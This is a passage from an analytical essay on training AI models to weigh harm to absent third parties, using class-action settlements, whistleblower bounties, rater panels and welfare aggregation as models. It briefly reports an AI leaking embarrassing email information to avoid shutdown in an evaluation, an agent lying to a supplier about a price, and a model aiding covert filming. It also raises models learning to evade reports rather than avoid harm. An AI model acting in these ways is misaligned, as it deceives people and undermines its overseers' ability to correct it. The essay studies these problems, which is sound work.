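- If Clearview was sold or listed on a stock exchange, the class would receive the equivalent of a 23% stake.
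- A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell that stake or, until the end of September 2027, demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval.
- Each Illinois resident would receive ten shares of the money, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one.

Clearview was worth about $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth about $52 million. The lawyers could take up to 39.1% of that, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview settles BIPA lawsuit, plaintiffs take 23% of company*. That would leave about $32 million for a class that included almost anyone in the country whose face had appeared online. If 100 million people claimed, they would average 32 cents each. If 4 million claimed, they would average about $8.

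The settlement would not have required Clearview to change its business. Attorneys general from 24 states and the District of Columbia supported two class members who appealed. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that the states wanted a ban on using members' faces or, failing that, a way for everyone in the country to opt out of the database. The two members also objected that the class would earn more if Clearview grew. Class members would then have gained from the conduct they were suing over, much like raters with a stake in the behaviour they rate.

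The appeals court accepted both features. Hamilton reasoned that the claims were weak outside Illinois, that a trial might bankrupt Clearview before it paid anyone, and that an earlier settlement had already limited the company. That 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, an advocacy group, stopped Clearview from giving private customers access except in compliance with Illinois law. So the main change in Clearview's conduct came from that suit, while the class action offered money.

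But in July 2026 the court cancelled the approval for another reason. Every plaintiff who endorsed the settlement lived in one of the four favoured states. They also belonged to the nationwide class, but someone with both kinds of claim cares only about the total and has no reason to argue for a larger nationwide share. No plaintiff or lawyer represented only the people who would receive one share each. Hamilton held that, without such a representative, a court could not tell whether the division was fair. The case has gone back to the lower court, where any new settlement would need separate representation for this group.

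Illinois residents did best because their state has a Biometric Information Privacy Act, which sets damages at $1,000 if a company was careless and $5,000 if it broke the law recklessly or on purpose. People in most other states had no comparable law to use against Clearview. Copyright law also sets damages, at up to $150,000 for each book. Fixed damages give lawyers an incentive to sue over harm that is hard to measure, and lawmakers can weaken that incentive by changing the amount. Illinois did so in 2024, when it limited people to one recovery each instead of one per scan. In April 2026 the same appeals court applied the limit to pending suits, as Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains.

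### Who supervises the lawyer

A paying client can fire a lawyer who settles for too little. But a class member with 32 cents at stake has no reason to read the settlement, so the lawyer represents millions of people who give no instructions.

The lawyer's interests can differ from the members'. Suppose a company offers $10 million early in a case, and the lawyer's share is 30%. Going to trial would take another 9,000 hours of work and bring a 60% chance of winning $30 million. On average, a trial would raise the members' total from $7 million to $12.6 million and the lawyer's fee from $3 million to $5.4 million. The lawyer would earn only about $267 for each extra hour, whereas the lawyers in the Anthropic case charged between $550 and $2,250 an hour. A lawyer who could earn those rates on another case would rather settle, although the members would do better on average at trial.

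Named plaintiffs are supposed to guard against this, but in the Clearview case all eight original plaintiffs refused the settlement, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four who accepted it. The lead lawyers said the eight were following other attorneys' strategies, such as seeking only changes to Clearview's conduct or litigating until the company went bankrupt. Hamilton called the replacement a potential "red flag" and told the lower court to examine the reasons for it if the parties settle again.

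Judges can also limit the lawyers' fees. In the Anthropic case, the lawyers first asked for $300 million, then for $187.5 million. The judge thought even the lower figure would be a windfall and awarded $101.6 million, about 6.8% of the fund. He multiplied the lawyers' hours by their hourly rates to get $27.1 million, then multiplied that by 3.75 to reflect the risk and the quality of their work. The difference between the first request and the award is about $450 for each claimed book.

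Cutting fees too far would discourage lawyers from taking on risky cases. If a firm is paid 3.75 times its normal rates when it wins and nothing when it loses, it must win about 27% of equally costly cases to earn its normal rates overall. If it were paid twice its normal rates, it would have to win half of them. Two law firms that the judge excluded from the fees have appealed, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

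Objectors can also expose a bad settlement, though few people object. The Clearview settlement affected much of the country's population and drew 16 objections, but an appeal by two people overturned it.

### Whether class actions prevent harm or mainly pay lawyers

A class action might deter companies even if hardly any victims collect, because what matters to the company is how much it pays, not who receives it. A company that weighs only money is deterred if

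p × S > G

where p is the chance of having to pay, S is the total cost of a settlement and G is the gain from the misconduct. The claims rate affects S only if unclaimed money goes back to the company.

Suppose a settlement offers $70 to each of a million people, and 4% of them claim. If the company keeps the rest, the claimants receive $2.8 million in total. If the lawyers' fee is 30% of the full $70 million, the lawyers receive $21 million, more than seven times as much as their clients. The company pays $23.8 million in all, about a third of the advertised amount. If unclaimed money must go to the other claimants or to charity, the company pays the full $70 million. The Anthropic settlement follows this stricter rule, so a lower claims rate would have increased the payment per book without saving Anthropic any money.

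The CFPB made the best-known case for class actions in a 2015 study. Jason Scott Johnston, a law professor and critic of the study, quoted its main results in testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2016). Over five years, at least 160 million people were eligible for relief from settlements worth $2.7 billion in cash, other benefits and legal fees, or about $17 per eligible person. The CFPB also said that the suits led companies to change questionable practices.

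Few people pursue such claims alone. Plaintiff Magazine's *Consumer Financial Protection Board considering important rule on arbitration agreements* reports that about 3,000 consumers a year sought relief individually, while class actions covered about 32 million. Some eligible people may not be paid, but if only 4% received anything, that would still be about 1.3 million people a year, more than 400 times the number who acted alone.

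Critics doubt that these totals are typical of class actions. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argues that settlements over bank overdraft fees dominate the evidence on compensation and deterrence. Banks know their customers and can often pay them automatically. In research cited by the FTC, Brian Fitzpatrick and Robert Gilbert studied 15 overdraft settlements, only two of which required members to file claims. The criticism matters for absent third parties because they have no account into which a company could pay the money. It does not apply to class actions that can pay members automatically.

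Johnston and Zywicki (2015), in *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Arbitration Study*, object that the CFPB compared class settlements with arbitrators' awards, even though most arbitrations settle and the study had no data on those settlements. Individual claims may therefore pay consumers better than the study suggests. Millions of consumers don't bring a claim, however, so the higher payments would help only the few thousand who do.

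The evidence that class actions mainly benefit lawyers is also incomplete. According to the FTC, the law firm Mayer Brown identified 40 settlements of suits from 2009 but could find participation rates for only six. Those rates ranged from 0.000006% to 98.72%, which is too wide a spread across too few cases to show what a typical settlement achieves.

Deterrence is even harder to establish. A company that changes a practice after a suit may have been about to change it anyway, and the settlements provide no information about companies that behaved well because they feared being sued. The CFPB's figures include no equivalent of Leder-Luis's estimate of what Medicare would have spent without certain whistleblower suits. Researchers could try to produce a similar estimate by comparing complaints about similar companies before and after some of them blocked class actions by their customers.

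### Arbitration clauses and people who signed nothing

Companies can block such suits by putting arbitration clauses in their contracts. These clauses require customers to take any dispute to a private arbitrator, usually one person at a time. The CFPB found that companies widely used them to prevent group claims, and in July 2017 it issued a rule against doing so for financial products. The US Treasury argued in *Limiting Consumer Choice, Expanding Costly Litigation* (2017) that the CFPB's data were too limited to support its conclusions. Congress overturned the rule later that year.

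An arbitration clause is part of a contract, so it generally cannot bind outsiders who never agreed to it. A chatbot's user may have accepted one when opening an account, but the outsiders in these cases did not accept one by living along the stream, publishing books or appearing in the photographs in Clearview's database. Outsiders may therefore find it easier than users to bring a class action, even though they have less influence over how a company trains its chatbot. The distinction is less clear when an outsider also has an account with the company, because the company might try to apply the clause to a dispute unrelated to that account.

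Outsiders still have to discover the harm and find one another. The Clearview suits began only after a newspaper investigated the company. If a chatbot gives thousands of homeowners the same bad advice about paint thinner, its logs may identify the homeowners but not the people downstream. Water samples could show how much harm the advice did without a report from every victim, but a court that wanted to pay those victims would probably have to advertise for them.

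## Training methods that give weight to absent people

A developer can protect the people along the stream without having to find them. It can train its model to follow a rule against harming outsiders, hire some of the people affected as raters, or count their losses in whatever the training maximises. None of these methods requires a victim to notice a harm and report it. But they all need something that users' ratings don't provide, such as a model that can identify who might be hurt, or an estimate of how much those people would lose.

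### Rules about outsiders

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should follow from those whose interests it should consider. Third parties can't give Claude instructions as users can, but their interests still count. When a user's instructions conflict with those interests, Claude should behave like a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others".

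The constitution has few strict rules for such conflicts. Askell and colleagues mostly list factors for Claude to weigh, including how likely and how severe a harm is, how many people it affects, whether they consented, and whether Claude would cause it directly. The homeowner's rating doesn't account for the number of people affected. However, the homeowner, not Claude, would pour out the paint thinner, and Anthropic generally treats harm that someone else carries out as less serious than harm Claude does itself. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for things nobody requested, though, and the homeowner asked only how to get rid of the thinner, so using the storm drain would be Claude's idea. The case would be harder if the homeowner had asked for directions to the nearest drain.

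Askell and colleagues also suggest imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message, because Claude's way of answering is more like a policy than a single choice. Their example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas, which most people ask out of curiosity or for safety. The exercise also helps with diffuse harm. The harm from one tin of thinner may seem negligible, but if 1,000 homeowners follow reply A, they gain 1,000 in total and the people downstream lose 10,000.

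OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. One of the three goals in the company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* is to prevent serious harm "to users or others". No single person along the stream suffers serious harm, so this goal covers them only if OpenAI adds their losses together. OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026, but the changes it lists in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and models' limits, not third parties.

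### How a rule becomes part of training

*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to rank responses and generate training data. Ranking works much like RLHF, but with an AI in place of the human rater. The model writes two replies, a language model picks the one that better fits a written principle, and these choices supply the reward. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) cites early studies in which this method did about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, and cost less. The AI judge is not an interested rater because it does not gain from the homeowner's shortcut.

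Suppose the judge picks reply B 99% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this means a score gap of about 4.6 in B's favour. If the developer adds this score to the one learned from homeowners, which favours A by 1, B leads by 3.6. With a β of 0.5, as before, the trained model gives reply A less than one time in a thousand.

However, the developer also decides how much each score counts. If the judge's score counts less than about 22% as much as the homeowners' score, reply A wins again. OpenAI's GPT-4o update in 2025 went wrong in a similar way.

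There is some evidence that training on text generated from a constitution changes how models behave. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and conversations in which an AI follows the principles of Claude's constitution. They used this text to train small add-ons for open models, which then showed less misaligned behaviour in tests. In one test, a model with access to email could leak embarrassing information to achieve its goal or avoid a shutdown. The training almost eliminated these leaks. But a leak has an obvious victim, so this result doesn't show whether such training would help people whom the conversation never mentions.

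### Whether models notice who could be hurt

A rule about outsiders helps little if the model doesn't detect that anyone else is involved. Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tested this with 2,902 harmful requests to an assistant built into smart glasses. Each came with a short video of what the wearer could see. The requests put at risk the wearer, someone in the video, someone out of view whom the wearer mentioned, or no identifiable person.

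The researchers asked nine models what the wearer wanted to do and whether it could cause harm. If it could, the model also had to name who would suffer, how, and with what result. A request counted as understood if the model got the action right and scored at least 3 out of 5 on the harm. The table gives the share of requests that each of four models understood, and the average for all nine.

| Model | Wearer at risk | Person in view | Person out of view | Nobody identifiable |
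|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 27.9% | 60.1% | 52.4% | 40.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25.7% | 60.3% | 56.5% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.8% | 84.4% | 78.2% | 67.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 65.0% | 92.4% | 88.8% | 80.7% |
| Average of nine | 28.6% | 54.2% | 51.1% | 41.1% |

Every model became worse at naming the affected person as the video and the request revealed less about that person. The people along the stream belong in the last column, because the homeowner's question doesn't mention anyone. Even Muse Spark, the best of the nine models, failed to understand about a fifth of such requests. But the models did worst when the wearer was at risk. Han and colleagues suggest that models may treat the risk as the wearer's own choice.

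The models did not always avoid a harm they had noticed. They refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of the others, counting a safe alternative as a refusal. When someone wanted to film another person secretly, Gemini correctly identified the victim and the loss of privacy but still suggested hiding the camera "among the potted plants".

The paint thinner question is probably harder than these tests because the homeowner shows no bad intent and nobody prompts the model to think about harm. The benchmark contains only harmful requests, so it can't measure how often models would wrongly identify victims in harmless ones. Most of the models were small, and larger ones may do better.

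### Asking the people downstream

Instead of relying on a model to think of the stream users, a developer could ask them to rate the replies. Their ratings would change surprisingly little. Each of them loses only 0.05 from reply A, so by the Bradley–Terry formula they pick reply B just 51% of the time. Homeowners pick reply A 73% of the time. If v is the share of raters who use the stream, the share of ratings in favour of reply A is

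0.731 × (1 − v) + 0.488 × v

This drops below half only when v is above about 95%. Even with equal numbers of homeowners and stream users on the panel, 61% of the ratings favour reply A. With a β of 0.5, training on those ratings would raise the model's use of reply A from 50% to 71%.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a general result that explains this. In their model, what RLHF learns from pooled ratings depends only on the share of ratings each answer receives. This is equivalent to picking a rater at random for every question and copying that person's choice. Since a stream user's choice is close to a coin toss, it dilutes the homeowners' choices but does little to oppose them.

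Even if the panel matches the affected population exactly, with 200 stream users for each homeowner, the trained model still gives reply A about 48% of the time. In that panel, 48.9% of ratings favour reply A, so the reward model learns a gap of 0.045 in reply B's favour. The developer would need about 7,800 ratings of this one question before 48.9% differed from 50% by two standard errors.

Counting everyone, the true gap is 9, about 200 times the learned gap. Pooling the ratings roughly averages the effects over 201 people, but the harm depends on their sum. A developer could correct this by multiplying the learned gap by 201, but would have to find out how many people use the stream, because the ratings don't contain that number.

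The calculation assumes that people with little at stake choose almost at random. But real stream users might say no on principle every time they are asked whether strangers should pour solvent into the stream. If they all did, they would need to make up only about 32% of raters to turn the result against reply A.

But consistent voting can cause the opposite mistake, because a vote count doesn't measure how much each person has at stake. Suppose reply A were worth 20 to the homeowner instead of 1. It would then be the better reply by 10 overall, but it would lose by 200 votes to 1 if everyone always picked the reply they preferred.

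### What the ratings are for

How many stream users a developer needs depends on why it is asking them. Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can have:

- In *extension*, raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. OpenAI's researchers described their 2022 InstructGPT project in this way, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.
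- In *evidence*, raters tell the designers something they may not know, such as whether an answer is harmful or what a community finds offensive.
- In *authority*, raters help decide how the system should behave because they represent the public. The designers then have reason to follow the raters' decision even if they disagree with it.

If raters only apply the designers' judgment to more cases, the developer doesn't need stream users as raters. It can tell its usual annotators to mark down advice that would lead to water pollution. But that works only if the designers have thought of the problem.

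If the developer wants evidence, one stream user who knows where the drain leads may be enough. Coyne cites the argument that often only the people in a situation can foresee how a decision will harm them. This calls for a wide range of raters, though groups need not be represented in proportion to their size. Coyne adds that it is counterproductive to recruit people for their knowledge of different harms and then average out their judgments. This happens with the balanced panel of homeowners and stream users.

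Authority requires a random or representative sample of the public. In a city of 100,000 people, only about two of every 1,000 raters in such a sample would be stream users. The other 998 might still protect the stream if they knew and cared about it, but they would not be speaking from experience.

Coyne recommends a separate procedure for each quality, with raters suited to it. People who know about harm to outsiders could then provide the facts about it, while ordinary users judge whether a reply is clear. Coyne acknowledges that someone still has to decide how much each quality counts, and suggests asking which of the three roles suits that decision.

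The same distinction applies to written rules. When a company writes its own constitution, the AI judge applies the company's judgment, but it also draws on what it learned from human writing about what words like "harmful" mean. In a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group of the public from outside the company chooses the principles. This gives outsiders some say, although the group may not include anyone who uses the stream.

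### Adding up everyone's welfare

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate how much each person gains or loses, which avoids the problem of counting votes. They describe the difference between two replies as a list of numbers, α, one for each relevant feature. Person n's preferences are a second list, θₙ, of how much each feature matters to that person. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives θₙ · α, the difference in that person's utility between the two replies.

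They then summarise a model's effects in an *impact vector*:

ψ = average over all questions of α × (p − ½)

Here p is the chance that the model picks the first reply. Subtracting ½ compares the model with one that picks at random. Person n's welfare is θₙ · ψ.

The paint thinner question needs two features, saving a drive and polluting the stream. Reply A has both and reply B has neither, so α is (1, 1). The homeowner's preferences are (1, 0) and each stream user's are (0, −0.05). If the model gives reply A 88% of the time, its impact is (0.38, 0.38). Compared with a random choice, the homeowner gains 0.38 and each stream user loses 0.019. Together, the 200 stream users lose 3.8, so the total for everyone is about −3.4. A model that always gives reply B has an impact of (−0.5, −0.5) and a total of +4.5.

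The sum counts the stream users whether or not they rated anything. Total welfare is

w₁(θ₁ · ψ) + w₂(θ₂ · ψ) + … + w_N(θ_N · ψ)

where the weights w show how much each person counts. This total is linear in ψ, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the impacts a model can achieve form a convex shape with flat sides. Finding the best impact is therefore a standard linear optimisation problem, and they also show how to turn the solution back into a model. Without further conditions, the best model answers each question in whichever way gives the higher weighted total.

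### Limits on harm

Maximising the total can leave some people badly off, so Wojtowicz and colleagues add limits. The simplest is a floor under each person's welfare:

θₙ · ψ ≥ bₙ

A floor of zero means nobody does worse than they would if the model chose at random. The solution gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below their floor.

This rule can go wrong in the paint thinner case because it protects the homeowner too. If this were the only question, the model could satisfy everyone's floor only by giving reply A exactly half the time. Giving it less often would put the homeowner below zero, and giving it more often would put the stream users below zero. In practice, the floor applies to a person's average over all questions, so the homeowner could lose on this one and gain on others.

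A slightly lower floor of −0.03 would not protect the stream users, because each of them is only 0.025 worse off than with a random choice even if the model always gives reply A. Individual floors suit someone like the sister in a quarrel, who may bear a large loss alone. To protect the stream users, the developer has to add up their losses, either in the total or through a floor for the whole group, which Wojtowicz and colleagues also allow.

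Another of their limits caps how much everyone else may lose when the model accommodates any one person. This limit reduces the influence of people whose preferences harm others, whereas a floor gives more weight to people who are harmed. It suits the stream better than individual floors do. Whichever of the 201 people is left out, the others as a group are better off with reply B, so the limit allows the model to give reply B every time.

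### What the method did with real choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied these rules to four sets of human choices:

- Which of two patients should receive a kidney, with about 400 choices per person and five features.
- Where a charity should send donated food, with 45 choices from each of 19 people involved in the programme and seven features.
- Which group of characters to save in a trolley problem, with 20 types of character.
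- Which chatbot reply is better, with 2,387 people and 15 features.

The researchers estimated each person's preferences and calculated how everyone would fare under different rules. For the chatbot replies, both ordinary RLHF and maximising total welfare left some people worse off than random choice would have. Floors on each person's welfare prevented losses beyond the chosen limit, but average welfare fell as the floors rose. Most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

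These results come from calculations based on estimated preferences, not from chatbots trained under the new rules. They also count only the welfare of the people who made the choices. For example, the kidney data record what respondents think about patients, not what the patients want.

The method can give weight to absent people, but nobody has shown that it does so in practice. A developer would have to know that the stream users exist and estimate what they care about without their ratings. The method also assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the chosen features, so if the developer leaves out pollution, the calculation omits the stream users' losses.

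### Raters who exaggerate

If ratings decide whose interests prevail, raters have a reason to exaggerate. Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose work Wojtowicz and colleagues describe, showed that raters can manipulate standard RLHF by misreporting their preferences. They proposed an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, which is approximately *strategyproof*, meaning that a rater can gain little by misreporting. A median limits how far one extreme rater can move the result, but it can also fail to reflect how much a minority stands to lose.

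In the stream example, exaggeration, like consistent voting, would protect the stream but also block reply A when that was the better reply.

A strategyproof rule does not prevent this second outcome. One such rule picks a person at random and follows that person's preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this rule can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible total welfare, because a large majority with weak preferences can outweigh a few people with a lot at stake. They found no such extreme case in their four datasets. They don't consider misreporting a major problem for today's chatbots, but expect it to matter more as AI systems make decisions that people openly fight over.

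### Rewarding an agent for other people's prospects

For AI agents that act in the world, a developer can put other people's interests directly into the reward. In *Be Considerate* (2021), Alamdari and colleagues gave agents a reward of roughly this form:

reward = a × agent's own reward + b × what others can expect to achieve afterwards

An agent that borrows a shared tool, for example, would lose reward by leaving it where nobody else could reach it. The agent estimates in advance how its actions will affect others' prospects, so nobody has to complain. Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in simple simulated grids. Changing the weights could make the agents behave anywhere from selfishly to selflessly.

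If the agent's own reward were the homeowner's gain, it would choose the depot once b was more than a tenth of a. The same threshold applies to a homeowner who cares about the neighbours. The difficulty is estimating what others want to do and how an action will affect them, which is much easier in a small simulated world than in a city.

### Whether to leave outsiders to liability law

One objection to all these methods is that protecting outsiders should be left to the law. If companies had to pay for the harm their models caused, they would have a reason to prevent it and could choose the cheapest way to do so. Courts would look at actual losses, and outsiders would not depend on a company's opinion of how much they matter. A company can rewrite its own rules or give those rules little weight in training. A Lawfare article on Anthropic's constitution points out that political constitutions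 limit rulers to protect the people they rule, and that Anthropic's document is not meant to do this.

Liability works well when victims can find out what happened and prove it. Suppose the company captures the homeowner's whole gain of 1 from reply A, and a successful suit costs it the full loss of 10. Reply A is then unprofitable if the company expects to pay in more than 10% of cases. But the stream users are unlikely to sue. If the chance of paying were only 1%, courts would have to award more than 100, over ten times the harm, to deter the company.

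The law also does not cover every harm. The sister who never gets an apology, for example, probably has no claim against a chatbot company. Even a company that fears lawsuits still needs training methods like these to change how its model behaves. Liability can give it a reason to use them and to give outsiders' interests enough weight.

The two approaches could conflict if a company used outsiders' ratings as an excuse. Coyne warns that treating raters as independent experts or representatives can make developers seem less responsible, even when they keep most of the control. A company that had consulted a few stream users might argue that those users had approved its model. To prevent this, courts could hold the company responsible for harm to outsiders, whoever it had consulted.

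## What reporting regimes imply for training on feedback

A developer has to learn about outsiders' losses before it can account for them in training. The table compares ordinary chatbot ratings with the ways governments and courts get this information.

| Regime | Who reports | What they know | What they can gain or lose | Who checks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot ratings | The user | Their own conversation | They gain from the advice itself | Nobody | Everyone outside the conversation |
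| Rechecked audits | Auditors assigned at random | Readings they took at the plant | Pay depends on accuracy | Technicians who repeat some readings | Harm that instruments don't measure |
| Qui tam suits | Mostly employees | Internal records and what managers knew | 15% to 30% of the recovery, but perhaps their job | The Justice Department and courts | Harm that costs the government nothing |
| Ship bounties | Crew members | Hidden pipes and false logs | Up to half the fine, but perhaps their career at sea | The Coast Guard and courts | Dumping that no crew member reports |
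| Idling bounties | Passers-by | What they can film | 25% or 50% of the fine | City officials and a hearings office | Streets where few people film |
| Class actions | A few plaintiffs and their lawyer | Their own losses, and what the suit uncovers | A share of the settlement, or years of unpaid work for the lawyer | A judge | Harm that nobody discovers or that differs from person to person |

In every regime except chatbot ratings, someone who doesn't work for the offender checks the information. The bounties and lawsuits pay only after that check, and the money comes from the offender, so a person who lost nothing can be paid for exposing a stranger's loss.

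The regimes differ in how much a person loses by making a mistaken report. A relator whose case fails may have given up a job for it, while a New Yorker loses a few minutes of filming. They also differ in how much harm they count. Class actions are meant to add up everyone's losses, including those of people who never speak up, whereas a bounty covers one ship or one truck at a time.

All the legal regimes depend on laws that define the offence. No law limits how much pollution a chatbot's advice may cause, so a developer that copied one of these regimes would have to write its own definition of harm and apply it to its own product.

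Penalties are easier to apply in training than in law enforcement. A fine deters only companies that expect to pay it, and a court may hesitate to fine a company twenty times the harm it did. Training changes the model directly, whether or not the model predicts a penalty, and a developer can deduct any number from the model's score without treating anyone unfairly.

### Paying annotators, staff and business partners

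Qui tam suits work because insiders know things that victims can't find out. For an AI system, the insiders include annotators, who read many replies to the same question, and employees, who can see complaints and test results. Businesses that deal with the system also see part of its conduct. In Andon Labs' vending simulation, a soda supplier received an email that lied about a price, and matched that price. The supplier couldn't tell that the price was false, but someone with access to the developer's logs could have checked.

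Annotators are the most promising group to pay for reporting. They resemble the players in Schmolke and Utikal's experiment who neither gained nor lost from the misconduct. Few of those players would report it for nothing, but most would for a small reward. Payment made Afghan teachers less willing to report colleagues to the ministry, but an annotator who flags a reply doesn't get anyone dismissed. An engineer who reports their own team for ignoring complaints is more like the teachers.

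The annotator's ordinary pay could cancel out the reward. If a vendor scores annotators on how often they agree with one another, someone who marks down a harmful reply that the others like looks like a poor worker. A separate team would need to judge these flags, and an independent fund could pay for them, as the central pool paid Gujarat's auditors.

The reward should not grow with the damage, because insiders would then have a reason to delay reporting, as some sailors apparently did. A fixed payment to the first person who reports a new kind of harm would avoid this. But it would be much smaller than a relator's share, so it might not persuade an employee to risk a career.

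### Paying people who test the system from outside

Anyone can ask a public chatbot what to do with paint thinner and save the reply, much as anyone on a New York pavement can film an idling truck. The developer can then ask the same question to see whether the reply recurs. Neither step requires anyone along the stream to notice harm.

An outside tester doesn't know how often real users ask the question, though. Suppose one tester finds an elaborate prompt that produces advice doing 1,000 units of harm, but only one user a year would type it. Another reports the paint thinner reply, which does 10 units of harm each time and goes to 50,000 users a year. The second problem does 500 times as much harm a year, but only the developer has the records to work this out. If both reports earn the same, testers will look for whatever is easiest to find, just as New Yorkers filmed where trucks were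 plentiful.

Some harmful conduct also depends on a long private conversation or documents that a tester has never seen. A bounty for outsiders therefore works best for short, common questions and does not help the sister in a quarrel.

### Measuring harm that nobody reports

In a class action, people who do nothing still belong to the class. Training could similarly account for people who never complain by estimating their losses. A developer could sample conversations at random, have reviewers work out who else each one affected, and scale up the result to all conversations.

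If one episode (a conversation or a task) in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 10 harmful ones, though chance could easily make it 4 or 16. A sample of 100,000 contains about 100, give or take 20. A language model could do the first pass through so much reading, but even the best model in Han, Jeon and colleagues' test sometimes missed harm to people it could not identify. For harms like pollution, reviewers would also need measurements from outside the conversation.

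Someone must also represent the outsiders when the developer decides what counts as a loss. The Clearview settlement failed because the people who stood to receive least had no representative of their own. A panel that represents users and outsiders together has the same weakness, since its members may sacrifice the outsiders' interests for the users' convenience.

### From a report to a penalty

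Suppose people report 5% of harmful episodes, and each harmful episode costs outsiders 10. Of every 20 such episodes, the developer hears about one. To deduct 10 from each of them on average, it has to take the full 200 from that one:

penalty per confirmed report = harm per episode / share of harmful episodes reported = 10 / 0.05 = 200

In the paint thinner example, reply A would then score 1 for the homeowner's gain minus an average of 10, or −9, which is its true effect on all 201 people.

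The average deduction is right, but individual scores are very noisy. Nineteen of every 20 harmful replies keep their full reward, and a batch with 20 harmful replies has a 36% chance of containing no report. The deduction has a standard deviation of about 44, so an average over 1,900 harmful replies is still typically off by 1, which is as much as the homeowner gains. If the developer caps each deduction at 20 to keep training stable, the average deduction falls to 1 and reply A breaks even.

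The developer also has to know the 5% reporting rate. It could find 100 harmful episodes by random sampling and check how many had been reported. If five had, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 11%, and the right penalty from about 90 to 600.

### Why most reports may be false

A few harmless episodes will be reported too, and harmless episodes are far more common than harmful ones. If 1,000 of a million episodes are harmful and 5% of those are reported, there will be 50 true reports. If 0.1% of the 999,000 harmless episodes are also reported, there will be 999 false ones. The precision of reports is therefore 50 out of 1,049, or about 5%.

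The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions, again for a million episodes.

| Harmful episodes | Harmful ones reported | Harmless ones reported | True reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 999 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 1% | 200 | 9,990 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 0.01% | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 0.1% | 500 | 990 | 34% |

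The second row could describe a generous reward, which brings in four times as many true reports and ten times as many false ones. Existing programmes have mostly done better than 5%. About 60% of New York's idling complaints seem to succeed, and the government recovered money in 26% of qui tam suits up to 2009. But the New Yorkers who complain film the offence themselves, and people who bring qui tam suits usually have documents.

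Reports with a precision of 5% are still useful. Checking all 1,049 reports at $20 each would cost about $21,000, or $420 for each confirmed harm. Finding one harmful episode would take about 21 checks this way, compared with about 1,000 by random sampling. Reports are therefore a cheap way to discover what kinds of harm occur, but random samples are better for estimating how common each kind is.

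Skipping the checks would be riskier, though less so than the precision of the reports suggests. With a penalty of 200 for every unchecked report, harmless episodes would lose 0.2 on average and harmful ones 10, so harmful replies would still score well below harmless ones. That holds only if false reports are spread evenly across harmless conduct. Suppose a group of landlords dislikes a chatbot's accurate advice about tenants' rights and reports 5% of those replies. Each such reply would then lose 10 on average, as much as advice that leads to a stream being polluted.

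### Treating silence as proof of safety

For a harm of 10, the penalty of 200 is correct only if people report the harm 5% of the time. If victims report another kind of harm of the same size half the time, the average deduction is 100, and the model becomes far too cautious. If they report a third kind only 0.4% of the time, the average deduction is 0.8, so a reply that gives the user a benefit of 1 still comes out ahead, and training makes it more common. With a single penalty, training would therefore shift the model from harms that people often report to harms that they rarely report.

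Reporting rates do vary in this way. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database of AI incidents. Someone has to detect it, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it, and the database has to pick up the report and judge it relevant. If half of all cases passed each filter, fewer than 2% would pass all six. Mengesha and colleagues expect dramatic harm to an English-speaking individual to get through most easily. Their example at the other extreme is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. None of those people has the resources to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the model is eventually replaced without anyone identifying the problem.

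Changes in the number of reports can also mislead. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count combines how willing people are to report, how much they use AI, and how often each use does harm. In one database they searched, recorded cases of chatbots encouraging suicide or self-harm, or failing to discourage it, rose from two in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025. Only six of the twelve matching entries for 2025 described individual cases, so nearly all of the increase came from entries that each covered many people. One of these drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A company that publishes such a figure looks far worse in the count than one that keeps it private.

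*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes pooling reports from affected people to evaluate a system already in use. It lists several ways to handle unequal reporting, such as assuming that the differences are modest or verifying some of the reports. Verification would expose false reports, but it cannot show how many harms people failed to report. To estimate that number, the developer needs information that doesn't depend on anyone complaining, such as the repeat readings in Gujarat.

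Random inspection avoids the problem of unequal reporting because the developer sets the inspection rate. If the developer inspects 1% of episodes and deducts 1,000 for each harm of size 10 that it finds, the average deduction per harm is 10 whether the harm is obvious or diffuse, provided the inspectors can recognise both.

### Learning to avoid reports instead of harm

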